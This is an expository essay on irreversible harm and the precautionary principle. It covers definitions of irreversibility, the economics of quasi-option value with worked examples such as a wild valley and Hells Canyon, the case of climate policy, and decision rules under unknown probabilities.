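# Irreversible harm, the duty to take care, and freedom

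## What makes a harm irreversible

An irreversible harm is a loss that nobody can undo within the time and at the cost that matter to those affected. Examples include the death of a person and the extinction of a species. Philosophers, economists, judges and treaty drafters have often asked for more caution about such losses than their size alone would justify. The best-known statement of this idea is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference on environment and development adopted in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Principle 15 is one version of the precautionary principle, which is any rule that calls for protective measures before anyone has proven the threatened harm.

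The irreversibility of a harm may create a duty beyond those that its size and likelihood already create. That duty could restrict freedom, since precaution usually means that somebody has to refrain from felling, building or selling something. The harm would take freedom away too, because nobody can walk in, study or cut timber from a forest that no longer exists. Weighing these losses of freedom against each other requires knowing which harms count as irreversible, and the word is less clear than its use in treaties suggests.

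### The objection from the passage of time

Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives some everyday examples. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody will have that oil when they otherwise would have. Even where divorce is easy, a couple who divorce will still have been married. If all of these count as irreversible, the word doesn't distinguish some harms from others, and a special duty about irreversible harm would apply to everything.

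There is also the opposite problem. Pols and Romijn (2013) point out in *Irreversible Social Change* that somebody with unlimited time, energy and resources could in principle undo the effects of any change, and then nothing would be irreversible.

Sunstein replies to the first problem that irreversibility depends on how one describes the act. "Building a highway on this land in May" is irreversible by definition, since nothing else will happen on that land in May. "Having a highway on this land" is reversible, since a later government can remove the highway. People who worry about irreversible harm mean a lasting change in conditions, as in the second description. The objection works only by treating states as events. No one can undo a past event, but people can often influence whether a state of affairs returns.

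That still leaves open how long and how costly a return may be before it no longer counts as one. Pols and Romijn answer by tying the concept to a particular party, which may be a single person, a village or the whole of humanity. On their definition a change is irreversible for a party when three conditions hold:

- its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer;
- the party lacks, and cannot acquire, the means to undo them;
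- the change destroys something that the party has reason to regard as having no substitute, or creates something that has no functional equivalent.

Their main case is Tanzania, whose government granted foreign investors 99-year leases on land. Such a lease may be reversible for the country, but not for a farmer who worked the land, because he will die before it ends. They also distinguish local from universal irreversibility. Local people may be unable to repair large-scale deforestation that a coordinated international effort might still reverse, but nobody can bring back a language after its last speaker has died.

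The same physical event can therefore be reversible for rich people and irreversible for poor ones. Pols and Romijn add that such harms tend to build on each other, because a community that has lost land or savings has less to use in undoing the next loss. This seems right, and it gives the concept a moral significance that a purely physical definition would lack. Their third condition is more doubtful because it treats whether something has a substitute as part of whether its loss can be reversed, although in simple cases these questions can have different answers. The definition at the head of this section therefore keeps only time and cost.

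Irreversibility can be relative in this way and still be a useful concept, just as people use "expensive" sensibly even though what counts as expensive depends on the buyer's means. But whoever chooses the party, the time span and the acceptable cost of reversal largely decides whether a harm counts as irreversible.

### Description and evaluation

The mix of fact and judgement in calling a harm irreversible depends on which sense of the word is meant. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses in the literature on sustainable development and precaution. For each sense, it identifies what the term applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

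The thermodynamic sense of "irreversible" is the clearest example of a descriptive sense. A process is irreversible in this sense when it produces entropy, which is roughly the spreading-out of energy that never reverses on its own. Practically every process on the scale of everyday life does this. An ice cube melting in a glass is irreversible, yet nobody has suffered a loss and the freezer can make another. This sense is useless as a guide to caution because it applies to almost everything, which is also the problem with the objection from the passage of time.

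In medicine, "irreversible" describes damage to a living body that neither healing nor treatment can undo. The term involves a value judgment, since "damage" presupposes a healthy state worth returning to. *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death* reports the philosopher John Lizza's view that three things determine whether a loss of life functions is irreversible: the state of the body, outside physical factors such as the available medical technology, and the choices of individuals and societies. For example, a cardiac arrest that is irreversible on a mountainside may be reversible in a hospital, unless the patient has refused resuscitation.

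Economists apply the word "irreversible" to spending and to decisions. An investment is irreversible to the extent that its costs are sunk, meaning that the investor cannot get the money back. Spending on advertising is almost wholly sunk. The buyer of a government bond can resell it, and office equipment lies in between because it resells for well below what the buyer paid. This use of the word is descriptive, but calling a change "too costly to reverse" is a value judgment because it compares the cost of reversal with what the earlier state was worth.

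Environmental scientists draw on all of these senses, often without saying which. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 scientific articles and found 91 in which the terms were important to the argument, the rationale or the results. Of these, 74.7% gave no definition. Another 319 articles used the terms only in passing, 38.1% of them in connection with a warning. The review covers natural science published in English and leaves out work that treats society and ecosystem as one system, so its figures don't apply to economics or ethics. A missing definition doesn't prove confusion, because specialists may share an unstated one, as Buhr and colleagues allow, but readers from other fields, including the officials who act on the findings, do not share it.

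Buhr and colleagues found two uses of "irreversible" in the articles they reviewed. In the relative use, a change cannot be undone on a timescale that matters to people. A melted glacier, for example, may be gone for any human purpose and still return in geological time. In the categorical, or "terminal", use, no return is possible at all, as with extinction. The line between the two is not firm, because technology may change what can be reversed. The review gives heavy pollution of water as an example of terminal harm, but better cleaning technology could make it only relatively irreversible, and some researchers claim that they will one day be able to recreate extinct species.

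Small changes in a definition's wording can also change whether a harm counts as irreversible. In the glossary of its fifth assessment report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, called a disturbed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took. The sixth report instead compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". For example, the loss of an ice cap that melts in 200 years and would need 1,000 to regrow is irreversible under the older wording. Under the newer wording, it is irreversible for someone planning for the next century but reversible for someone considering a span of 5,000 years. Two influential studies of climate tipping points, which Buhr and colleagues single out, call a horizon of less than a hundred years "political" and one of 1,000 or 10,000 years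 "ethical".

Other changes are reversible, but only if people do more than undo what caused them. Suppose that fertiliser turns a clear lake murky, and that the water stays murky when farmers cut their use back to the earlier level. It clears only when they go far below that level. Ecologists call this pattern hysteresis. Reversal then depends on how much people are willing to do, and they may not be willing to do enough.

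Buhr and colleagues conclude that "irreversible" has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Scientists who call a change to an ecosystem irreversible usually imply that the change is for the worse. The word is still usable, but anyone who wants to derive a duty from it has more to justify, because the premise may already assume part of the moral conclusion. *A Conceptualisation of Irreversibility for Sustainable Development* (Jodoin 2024) returned to the problem of defining the term in a philosophy of science journal, seventeen years after Manson.

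### Irreparable, irreplaceable, catastrophic

Three neighbouring words often stand in for "irreversible", and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as the same.

A harm is irreparable when nothing the victim receives afterwards fully makes up for it. Burning a banknote is irreversible, but another note of the same value fully repairs the loss. A harm can also be irreparable even though its physical effects are reversed, as when a man attacks his friend and the wounds heal without a trace, but no payment or apology makes up for what he did.

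Courts tend to treat irreversible and irreparable harm as the same. American judges will order a temporary halt to a project only if the plaintiff faces irreparable harm, and in 1987 the Supreme Court wrote that environmental injury is "often permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". But many permanent losses can be compensated. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, comes closer by calling a loss irreparable if nothing can bring back the earlier state, or if what people can do is not enough. A burnt banknote would still be irreparable under the first part of that definition, even though another note can replace it, so it is better to keep the words separate.

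A good is irreplaceable if no substitute can provide its value, as with a particular person or a species. Its loss can still be reversible, as when thieves take a unique painting and the police return it undamaged. The loss can also be reparable, because compensation doesn't have to be a substitute. Pols and Romijn borrow an example from the philosopher Humphrey, in which a loaf of bread compensates somebody for the loss of a glass of water, though it is no substitute for water. Similarly, a man who loses his grandmother's ring may accept money and feel that the matter is settled, while knowing that no other ring can replace it.

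Finally, "catastrophic" refers to magnitude. A deep recession can put millions out of work and end with output and employment back where they were. The harm is then vast but recoverable for the economy as a whole, though not for a worker who lost his health along the way, because whether a harm is irreversible depends on whom or what it affects. Losing a wisdom tooth, Sunstein's example, is permanent but calls for no special precaution. Principle 15 is loosely drafted on this point, since its phrase "serious *or* irreversible", read literally, would cover a permanent but trivial change.

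### Lost flexibility and distinctive loss

The wisdom tooth example suggests a deflationary view, which Sunstein takes seriously, that permanence matters only because a harm that lasts longer is a bigger harm. Two hundred deaths from air pollution are worse than two hundred illnesses, and one can say so without the word "irreversible". On this view, irreversibility only makes a harm more serious, and a duty to avoid irreversible harm is just the ordinary duty to avoid great harm. Sunstein thinks that irreversibility also involves two further ideas.

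On the first conception, an irreversible step is wrong because it takes away the flexibility to act on what we learn later. Someone who does not yet know how bad an outcome will be, but expects to learn more, has a reason to pay to keep the choice open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Economists call the extra value of being able to learn before choosing "quasi-option value". Sunstein thinks this conception fits climate change best, where greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries and the extent of the damage remains uncertain.

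Some harms are irreversible because they cause a distinctive loss. When people mourn a species or a wild river, they mean that something unique is gone and that no amount of another good can replace it. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable with money. Sunstein says this does not make them infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions for their children but not others, and people will pay something, though not everything, to save a beach. Incommensurability describes how people value these goods, but it does not determine how much a society should spend on them.

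The two conceptions can give opposite answers. Suppose biologists knew everything about a rare beetle, including that nobody would ever have a use for it. With nothing left to learn, flexibility would have no value, but the beetle's extinction would still be a distinctive loss. By contrast, a company about to sink a billion dollars into an untested kind of factory may be wise to wait a year, even though no unique good is at stake. There are therefore two arguments for special care about irreversible harm, one based on what people may still learn and the other on what kind of thing they stand to lose. An objection that defeats one may not defeat the other. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) applies both ideas to medicine and public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics.

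Both branches face the same difficulty because holding back can be irreversible too. A society cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. Sunstein also cites a court order to close a forest road. Closing it would have protected the forest from loggers but exposed it to infection, because nobody could then have removed the diseased trees. Two-sided irreversibility means that acting and holding back each close off something for good. In such situations, irreversibility alone cannot settle the choice, and people have to compare how large and how likely the losses from each course would be.

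### Duty and freedom

Whether a duty exists is a separate question from how strong it might be. A duty of care is an obligation to look for, weigh and guard against harm that one's action may cause, but it does not forbid the action. The American National Environmental Policy Act requires only that agencies look for harm. Federal agencies must study a project's effects, including any irreversible commitment of resources, but may go ahead afterwards. The timing of the study still matters. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, explained why courts should sometimes stop work until the study is done. Officials are unlikely to tear down what they have nearly finished building, so a decision made without the study tends to become permanent, whatever the study later shows.

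What careful people should do also depends on what they know. Under risk, in the sense that goes back to the economist Frank Knight, they can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Under deep uncertainty, they have no well-founded probabilities for the outcomes that matter. Averages over outcomes then help little, and some theorists turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

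Freedom also has several meanings, and how precaution affects freedom depends on which one is meant. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by others with what one might do. If a government forbids a landowner to fell an ancient wood on which a village depends, the ban reduces the landowner's negative liberty, whether or not the wood could grow back.

Non-domination is the freedom of not being subject to another person's unchecked power, even if that person never uses it. Without the ban, the villagers live at the landowner's mercy, even if he is kind and never touches a tree. But the ban may put everybody at the mercy of an official who can forbid whatever he likes, unless law and courts restrain him.

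Freedom over time means the options open to a person or a society at the moment of choice and at every later stage. Pols and Romijn argue that irreversible harm is a special wrong because it permanently closes off options for action, and so narrows the ways in which people can live well or survive at all. The ban takes one option from the landowner now and keeps many open for people who may not yet be born. But a ban can also narrow freedom over time if it turns into lock-in, a self-sustaining state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change.

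## The value of waiting, and when there is none

Sunstein's first reason for taking special care with irreversible steps was that they remove the flexibility to act on what people learn later. Economists have studied the value of that flexibility since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied investments that permanently damage nature when nobody yet knows how large the loss will be. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such investments to some extent. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

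Both papers corrected the usual form of cost-benefit analysis. Under that method, an analyst adds up a project's expected gains and losses, giving later ones somewhat less weight, and recommends the project if the total, its net present value, is above zero. The method allows for uncertain outcomes, but it treats every project as a choice between starting now and never starting, and so ignores that people may know more next year.

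### A valley and two periods

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give a simple version of the model in *Option Value*. A government owns a wild valley. In the first period it either develops the valley or keeps it wild. It then learns how much the development is worth compared with the untouched valley. In the second period it can choose again only if it kept the valley wild, because development can't be undone.

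Suppose developing the valley brings a gain of $15 million in the first period. In the second period, the development will turn out to be worth either $40 million more than the untouched valley or $60 million less, with equal probability. Keeping the valley untouched throughout counts as zero and, for simplicity, gains in both periods count equally. The government has three plans to compare.

| Plan | If the later value is +40 | If the later value is −60 | Average |
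|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 15 + 40 = 55 | 15 − 60 = −45 | 5 |
| Never develop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 40 | 0 | 20 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares only the top two rows. Developing now is worth 5 on average and never developing is worth nothing, so the analyst recommends the project. This is a mistake because waiting, the option in the bottom row, is better. A government that waits gives up the first-period gain of 15, but it avoids the loss of 60 because it develops only if the news is good.

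The advantage of waiting depends on whether the government learns before or after it settles its plan for the second period. If it learns first, it takes the better course in each case, which is worth 40 or 0, for an average of 20. If it has to settle the plan first, it can rely only on the development's average later value, which is −10, so its best choice is to leave the valley alone. The average of the best outcomes is never lower than the best of the average outcomes. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which Fisher and Hanemann use to prove that the prospect of learning never strengthens the case for developing at once.

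Their proof makes the simplifying assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so it is always best to develop either the whole valley or none of it. The result does not hold in general for projects that people can carry out in part, and much of the later dispute comes from such projects.

The argument for waiting holds even if nobody dislikes risk. A risk-averse person prefers a certain 10 to an even chance of 0 or 20. The government in the example looks only at averages, so it is indifferent between those two, and it waits because waiting has the higher average. Even a bold gambler would wait in this case, so precaution here isn't the timidity that many people take it to be. A risk-averse government would have a further reason to wait, since developing now could bring anything from a gain of 55 to a loss of 45.

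### Two ways to measure the option

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the valley its quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of keeping the valley in the first period to a government that expects to learn before it chooses again, minus the value to one that can also develop later but expects to learn nothing. The first value is 20. The second is 0, because a government that expects to learn nothing would never develop at an average loss of 10. The quasi-option value is therefore 20.

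This raises the immediate gain needed to justify developing now from 10 to 30. Without learning, the gain only has to exceed the average later loss of 10. With learning, it has to exceed both that loss and the 20 that the government could get by waiting. For any gain between 10 and 30, a government relying on conventional analysis would approve a project that it ought to put off.

A second measure comes from the study of business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can usually delay it while they wait for news about prices and costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in a 1994 book that treated the chance to invest like a financial option. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, as economists now call it, is the worth of the best plan when one can choose now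 or later, minus the worth of the best plan when one must choose now or never. In the example these are worth 20 and 5, so the option value is 15. The government should pay at most this much to be able to wait, so if guarding the valley for another period cost more than 15, it would do better to develop now.

Economists have mixed up the two values. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that they were formally equivalent. Its derivation cancels the first-period benefits on both sides, which is legitimate only if the best plan without learning is also to hold off. In the valley, a government with a now-or-never choice would instead develop and gain 5, which is exactly the difference between the two values. Mensink and Requate corrected Fisher in 2005, and Traeger later worked out the general relation. The confusion still affects practical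 advice. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses that name for what Traeger would call the Dixit–Pindyck value. Both values lead to the same decision if used correctly, but an analyst who subtracts the wrong one from the project's value may get the decision wrong.

Neither number measures how bad the worst outcome is. If the possible loss in the valley were 600 instead of 60, waiting would still be worth 20, and the quasi-option value would still be 20. Developing now would be worth −265, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it without any theory of options. The value of waiting matters most for projects that look mildly attractive on average but could turn out well or badly. When people cite it to argue against risking a catastrophe, their argument often depends on the size of the catastrophe instead.

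### Estimates from a canyon and a cornfield

Irreversibility can justify restraint even when people have nothing to learn. Suppose everyone knows that developing the valley will gain 15 in the first period and lose 20 in the second. If the government could undo the development at no cost, it would develop, take the 15 and restore the valley before the second period. Since it cannot undo the development, it should not start, because the later loss outweighs the gain.

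Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, applied this reasoning to Hells Canyon on the Snake River, the deepest gorge in North America, where power companies wanted to build a hydroelectric dam. A dam's benefit is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of electricity. That saving would shrink over the dam's long life as improving technology made other power stations cheaper, but analysts usually fixed it at the date of construction. Meanwhile, demand for wilderness recreation was growing quickly, and no one could create another canyon to meet it.

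Since many of the canyon's benefits had no price, Fisher and colleagues calculated how much the untouched canyon would have to be worth in its first year for preservation to equal the dam over the whole period. In one of their central cases, they used a discount rate of 9% and assumed that recreational use would at first grow by 10% a year, and the value of a given amount of use by 5% a year. The required first-year benefit came to $80,122. From studies by the fish and game commissions of Oregon and Idaho, they estimated the actual first-year benefit at $895,000, about eleven times as much, with $420,000 from fishing and the rest from hunting. A traditional analysis would have left out the growth trends, compared the $895,000 with the dam's average annual benefit of $2.9 million, and favoured the dam.

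The conclusion held when they varied their assumptions. Across the discount rates and growth rates in their main results, the highest required first-year benefit was $147,422, about a sixth of the $895,000 they estimated. They also left out benefits they could not price, such as the canyon's use for scientific research. But all these cases assume decades of growth in recreation. With no growth, a benefit of $895,000 a year discounted at 9% is worth about $10 million, less than the $13.8 million at which they valued the dam. They also priced a day's fishing or hunting without a systematic study of demand. Their strongest point is that an analyst who assumes no change is also making a forecast, and probably a worse one.

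The Hells Canyon model contains no learning, so its result does not depend on quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann estimated quasi-option value using a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. It grows back every year without replanting, and breeders hoped to cross it with ordinary corn. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion to American consumers and producers of corn. They assumed a 90% chance that developing the land would bring some benefit, worth at most $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.11 billion for development and only $0.76 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so the government should not have developed the land unless the immediate gain exceeded that amount. The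 probabilities were invented, so the figure illustrates the method but is weak evidence of the actual value of waiting in this case.

The OECD chapter reviews a few of the scarce estimates from real decisions. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of tropical forest in Costa Rica justified keeping more of it. However, this mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa, either at once or after a year in which they could learn more. People implicitly valued the year of learning at more than three-quarters of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. The sample is small, and the two results concern different choices. Together they give no reason to expect that analysts could add a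 standard allowance for option value to every project.

### Conditions for waiting

The case for waiting to develop the valley depends on the government learning something in the meantime. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. In the example, a government that expects no news gets 0 by waiting and 5 by developing, so it should develop.

Most real cases lie somewhere between full knowledge and none. Suppose that the government commissions a study that gives the right answer with some known probability, whichever way the truth lies. If the study is right 60% of the time, even a favourable report leaves the average later value at zero, and the study is worthless. If it is right 80% of the time, a favourable report raises the average later value to 20, and since the report is favourable half the time, waiting is worth 10. The break-even point is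 70%. A government that expects a less reliable study than that should develop now. "We need more research" is therefore a reason for delay only if the research is likely to be good enough to change the decision. (All these figures take the even odds as given. If the government does not know the odds, as the OECD chapter notes, waiting can still help if it reveals them.)

The case for waiting also depends on how hard the project is to undo. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives an example in which a project costs 500, earns 200 at once and later brings either 1,000 or nothing. With a discount rate of 10%, investing now is worth about 155 and waiting about 227. But Treich notes that if the investor could recover the 500, it would always be best to invest first and pull out if the news was bad. Likewise, if the government could pay to restore the valley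 after developing it, developing now and restoring on bad news would be better than waiting whenever restoration cost less than 30. This fits the definition of irreversible harm in terms of cost, since the reason to wait grows gradually as a change becomes more expensive to undo.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the government learns the same amount whether it develops or not. They defend this for wild land, because people discover the uses of a plant by studying it, not by flooding its habitat. For many other projects the assumption is wrong. Engineers learn how a new type of reactor behaves mainly by running one, and doctors learn the effects of a drug by giving it to patients. If the only way to learn about the valley is to develop it, the government learns nothing by waiting, and the quasi-option value disappears.

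It is then often best to act on a small scale. Suppose that developing a tenth of the valley would reveal the value of the whole. The government would gain 1.5 from that tenth at once and lose 1 later on average. An informed choice about the remaining nine-tenths is worth 18, so the trial is worth 18.5. That is far better than developing everything at once, but slightly worse than waiting would be if the government could learn the same thing without developing anything.

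The chance to learn by acting can also be a reason to protect the environment. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (Van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2012) argues that even people who doubt that human beings cause global warming have an incentive to reduce emissions, because the climate's response would provide more information about what causes the warming than holding emissions steady would. The argument is a reply to some of these sceptics, who say that governments should do nothing until they know more.

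Delay can also destroy the opportunity. A company that waits may lose the licence to a competitor, and a patient who waits for a better treatment may die. The value of waiting falls in proportion to the chance that the option to develop the valley will vanish during the first period. If that chance is 75%, waiting is worth a quarter of 20, which is 5, the same as developing now. Above 75%, the government should develop at once. The threshold is high because there is so much to learn in this example.

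Impatience can also make it better not to wait. Traeger describes a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chance. Investing now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits to learn the return will invest only if it is 4, for a profit of 3, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average before any discount for the delay. If the investor values a gain in the next period at less than two-thirds of the same gain today, it is better to invest now. The information still has some value, but less than the investor would lose through the delay.

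### Sunk costs on both sides

Climate policy involves irreversibility on both sides. Suppose the project is a set of clean power stations instead of a development in a wild valley, and the country cannot recover their cost once it has built them. They will be worth 40 if warming is severe and −60 if it is mild. The calculation is the same as before, but this time it favours delaying the cut in emissions. A rule of avoiding irreversible steps until more is known therefore supports the environmentalist in the valley case and the owner of a coal-fired power station in this one.

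But greenhouse gases accumulate while a government waits, and it cannot quickly remove them from the air. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the conflict between this irreversibility and that of spending on pollution control. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves serious and permanent, but it may also want to spend less on pollution control, in case the equipment proves to be a waste. Which consideration is stronger depends on the costs, the damage and how long each of them lasts.

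Some economists had inferred from the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry that the prospect of better information calls for larger cuts in emissions now. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the known conditions under which that inference is safe. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model of the climate and the economy. For most of the parameter values they tried, they found that a government that expects to learn should cut emissions less today than one that does not.

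The irreversibility of today's emissions constrains people later only if they would then want to take gas out of the air faster than it leaves naturally. If the worst news would only make them want to emit much less, they can still do that. They will have to make deeper cuts at greater cost, which is a real loss, but not a loss of flexibility in the sense of the valley model. How far the finding applies outside the model therefore depends on how bad the worst news could be.

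Pindyck also studied the case in which both environmental damage and the spending to prevent it are irreversible, in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (2000). Saphores and Carr analysed when a society should invest in reducing a pollutant that builds up over time. They found that when uncertainty about the environment is small, no simple rule follows, because irreversible damage is a reason to act early and irreversible spending is a reason to wait. When the uncertainty is large enough, they found that society should curb emissions immediately. This is the opposite of the usual lesson from business investment, where more uncertainty is a reason to wait longer before spending.

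Irreversibility is still relevant to climate policy, but anyone who appeals to the value of waiting has to say which step society should delay and what will happen in the meantime.

### Prudence and risk aversion

In the valley model, the first decision matters to later learning only because it can remove an option. When pollution builds up, today's emissions leave people worse off later and exposed to more risk, even if they keep every option. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier precaution in this case.

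Gollier and colleagues imagine a good that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on the total amount consumed, minus whatever has decayed between the periods. They compare two economies that initially face the same risk. In one, scientists will report on the toxicity before the second period, while in the other, nobody will learn anything. The precautionary principle would have economic support if people who expect the report should consume less in the first period than people who do not.

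Expecting the report has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. People know they can adjust to the report, which makes them better off on average in the second period. They therefore have less reason to worry about the future and consume more now. But adjusting also makes their future more variable. If the news is good, they will consume a lot and expose themselves to more of the remaining risk, and if it is bad, they will cut back sharply. This variability is a reason to consume less now, as a kind of saving. Which effect is stronger depends on two features of people's preferences.

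Let v(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming an amount c. The first derivative v′ is the value of a little more consumption, and the second derivative v″ is the rate at which that value changes as consumption rises. v″ is negative because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, which measures how strongly a person dislikes a gamble. Absolute prudence, which the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990, is P = −v‴/v″, where v‴ is the third derivative. Prudence measures how much more a person will save when future income becomes less certain but stays the same on average. Risk aversion does not imply prudence, because a person can dislike gambles without saving more when future income is less certain.

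Gollier and colleagues found that better information brings precaution forward only if P is greater than twice A. This condition is necessary, and it is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if the utility function belongs to the family in which risk tolerance changes linearly with wealth. For any utility function outside that family, learning should make people more careful now in some cases and less careful in others.

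The condition is simple when people have constant relative risk aversion, which means that they feel the same about gambling a given share of what they have, however rich they are. A single number γ then describes their attitude, with v′(c) = c^(−γ). Differentiating gives A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so P is greater than 2A when γ is below 1.

Losing a tenth of one's consumption is equally bad for a rich person and a poor one when γ equals 1, and worse for the poor person when γ is above 1. Many people would find the second case more natural, and on that view the prospect of learning is a reason for less precaution today, as long as irreversibility plays no part. The evidence does not settle the matter. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds would take a value of about 30. They call their condition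 "quite restrictive but plausible", though "plausible" is less well supported than "restrictive".

They then add irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. If P is at least twice A, in the same three cases as before, the conclusion still holds and irreversibility pushes in the same direction. They also ran simulations in which 90% of early consumption stays toxic and each unit does damage worth either 1.15 or 0.8 units of consumption. With γ at 0.5, going from no information to the best information they considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4 when people could remove the stock, and to below 2 when they could not. With γ at 1, learning had no effect without irreversibility, but with it, learning lowered early consumption once the information was good enough. With γ at 2, learning raised early consumption without irreversibility. With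 irreversibility, better information could raise or lower it.

In this model the loss of flexibility is always a reason for more care, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry thought, but other effects of learning can outweigh it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the original argument holds more widely than economists had recognised. The argument still fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, which in models like that of Gollier and colleagues is the same as a high γ. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, accept that irreversibility supports the precautionary principle but say that these other effects leave the principle with a weak economic basis. That seems a fair judgement on pollutants that build up. It does not apply to all-or-nothing choices such as the valley, where the original proof needs no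 assumption about prudence or risk aversion.

### Whose losses count

All of these models have a single decision-maker who counts every gain and loss. When one person bears all the consequences, ignoring the value of waiting is a mistake about that person's own interests. An investor who builds a factory too early, for example, has acted unwisely but has wronged nobody.

Suppose the valley belongs to a private owner, who will receive the 15 and any later gain of 40, while the possible loss of 60 will fall on the villagers downstream. For the owner, developing now is worth 15 plus half of 40, which is 35, and waiting is worth only 20. Even an owner who understands option value has no self-interested reason to wait, because the loss that waiting could avoid would fall on other people. Waiting is the better plan only if the villagers' loss is counted together with the owner's gain. A government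 that counts both gets the original figures, 5 for developing now and 20 for waiting. But because it adds up gains and losses across different people, a large enough immediate gain to the owner would still outweigh the villagers' loss, whether or not anyone compensated them. Nothing in the model requires the owner to count the villagers' loss, or requires the villagers to accept it if the total favours the owner.

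## Rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown

A government that counts the villagers' losses as well as the owner's gains still needs probabilities to weigh them. In the valley example, good and bad news were equally likely, and the value of waiting depended on those odds. For many irreversible harms, nobody knows the probabilities, and officials have often treated that as a reason to do nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

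Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective environmental measures when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". They may still decline to act for other reasons, such as that the protection would cost too much or achieve too little.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson pointed out that the many wordings of the precautionary principle share a structure. Under each one, if an activity might cause a particular harm, and the evidence reaches a particular level, people should take a particular measure. Nobody can apply the principle until someone has specified the harm, the level of evidence and the measure.

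Another well-known version comes from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 researchers, lawyers, environmental campaigners and others from North America and Europe tried to agree on a definition.

| | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Wingspread statement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if some causes and effects are not fully established |
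| Remedy | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |

The Wingspread version is stronger in every row except perhaps the middle one, but it is no clearer. Turner and Hartzell argue in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that it leaves open who pays for precaution, what counts as a threat and how much precaution is too much. It also gives no guidance when protecting the environment conflicts with protecting health, as when a pesticide kills both malarial mosquitoes and birds. Carter and Peterson find the same vagueness in European Union law, which describes the principle as "enabling rapid response in the face of a possible danger". Vague wording may help delegates agree on a treaty, but an official deciding on a licence application needs a rule for choosing.

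### One decision under several rules

Suppose a company has engineered a bacterium that breaks down spilled oil. A regulator can allow its full release, allow a staged test in one closed bay, or ban it. The bacterium is either benign or harmful. If it is harmful, it would spread and destroy other marine life, and no one could recall it. The payoffs below are in invented units of overall benefit.

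| Option | Benign | Harmful | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −1000 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Staged test | +70 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the regulator knows the chance of harm, p, it can compare the options by their average, or expected, value. Release is worth 100 − 1100p, the staged test is worth 70 − 120p, and the ban is worth 0. Release is best while p is below 30/980, or about 3%. The test is best from there up to 70/120, or about 58%, and the ban is best above that.

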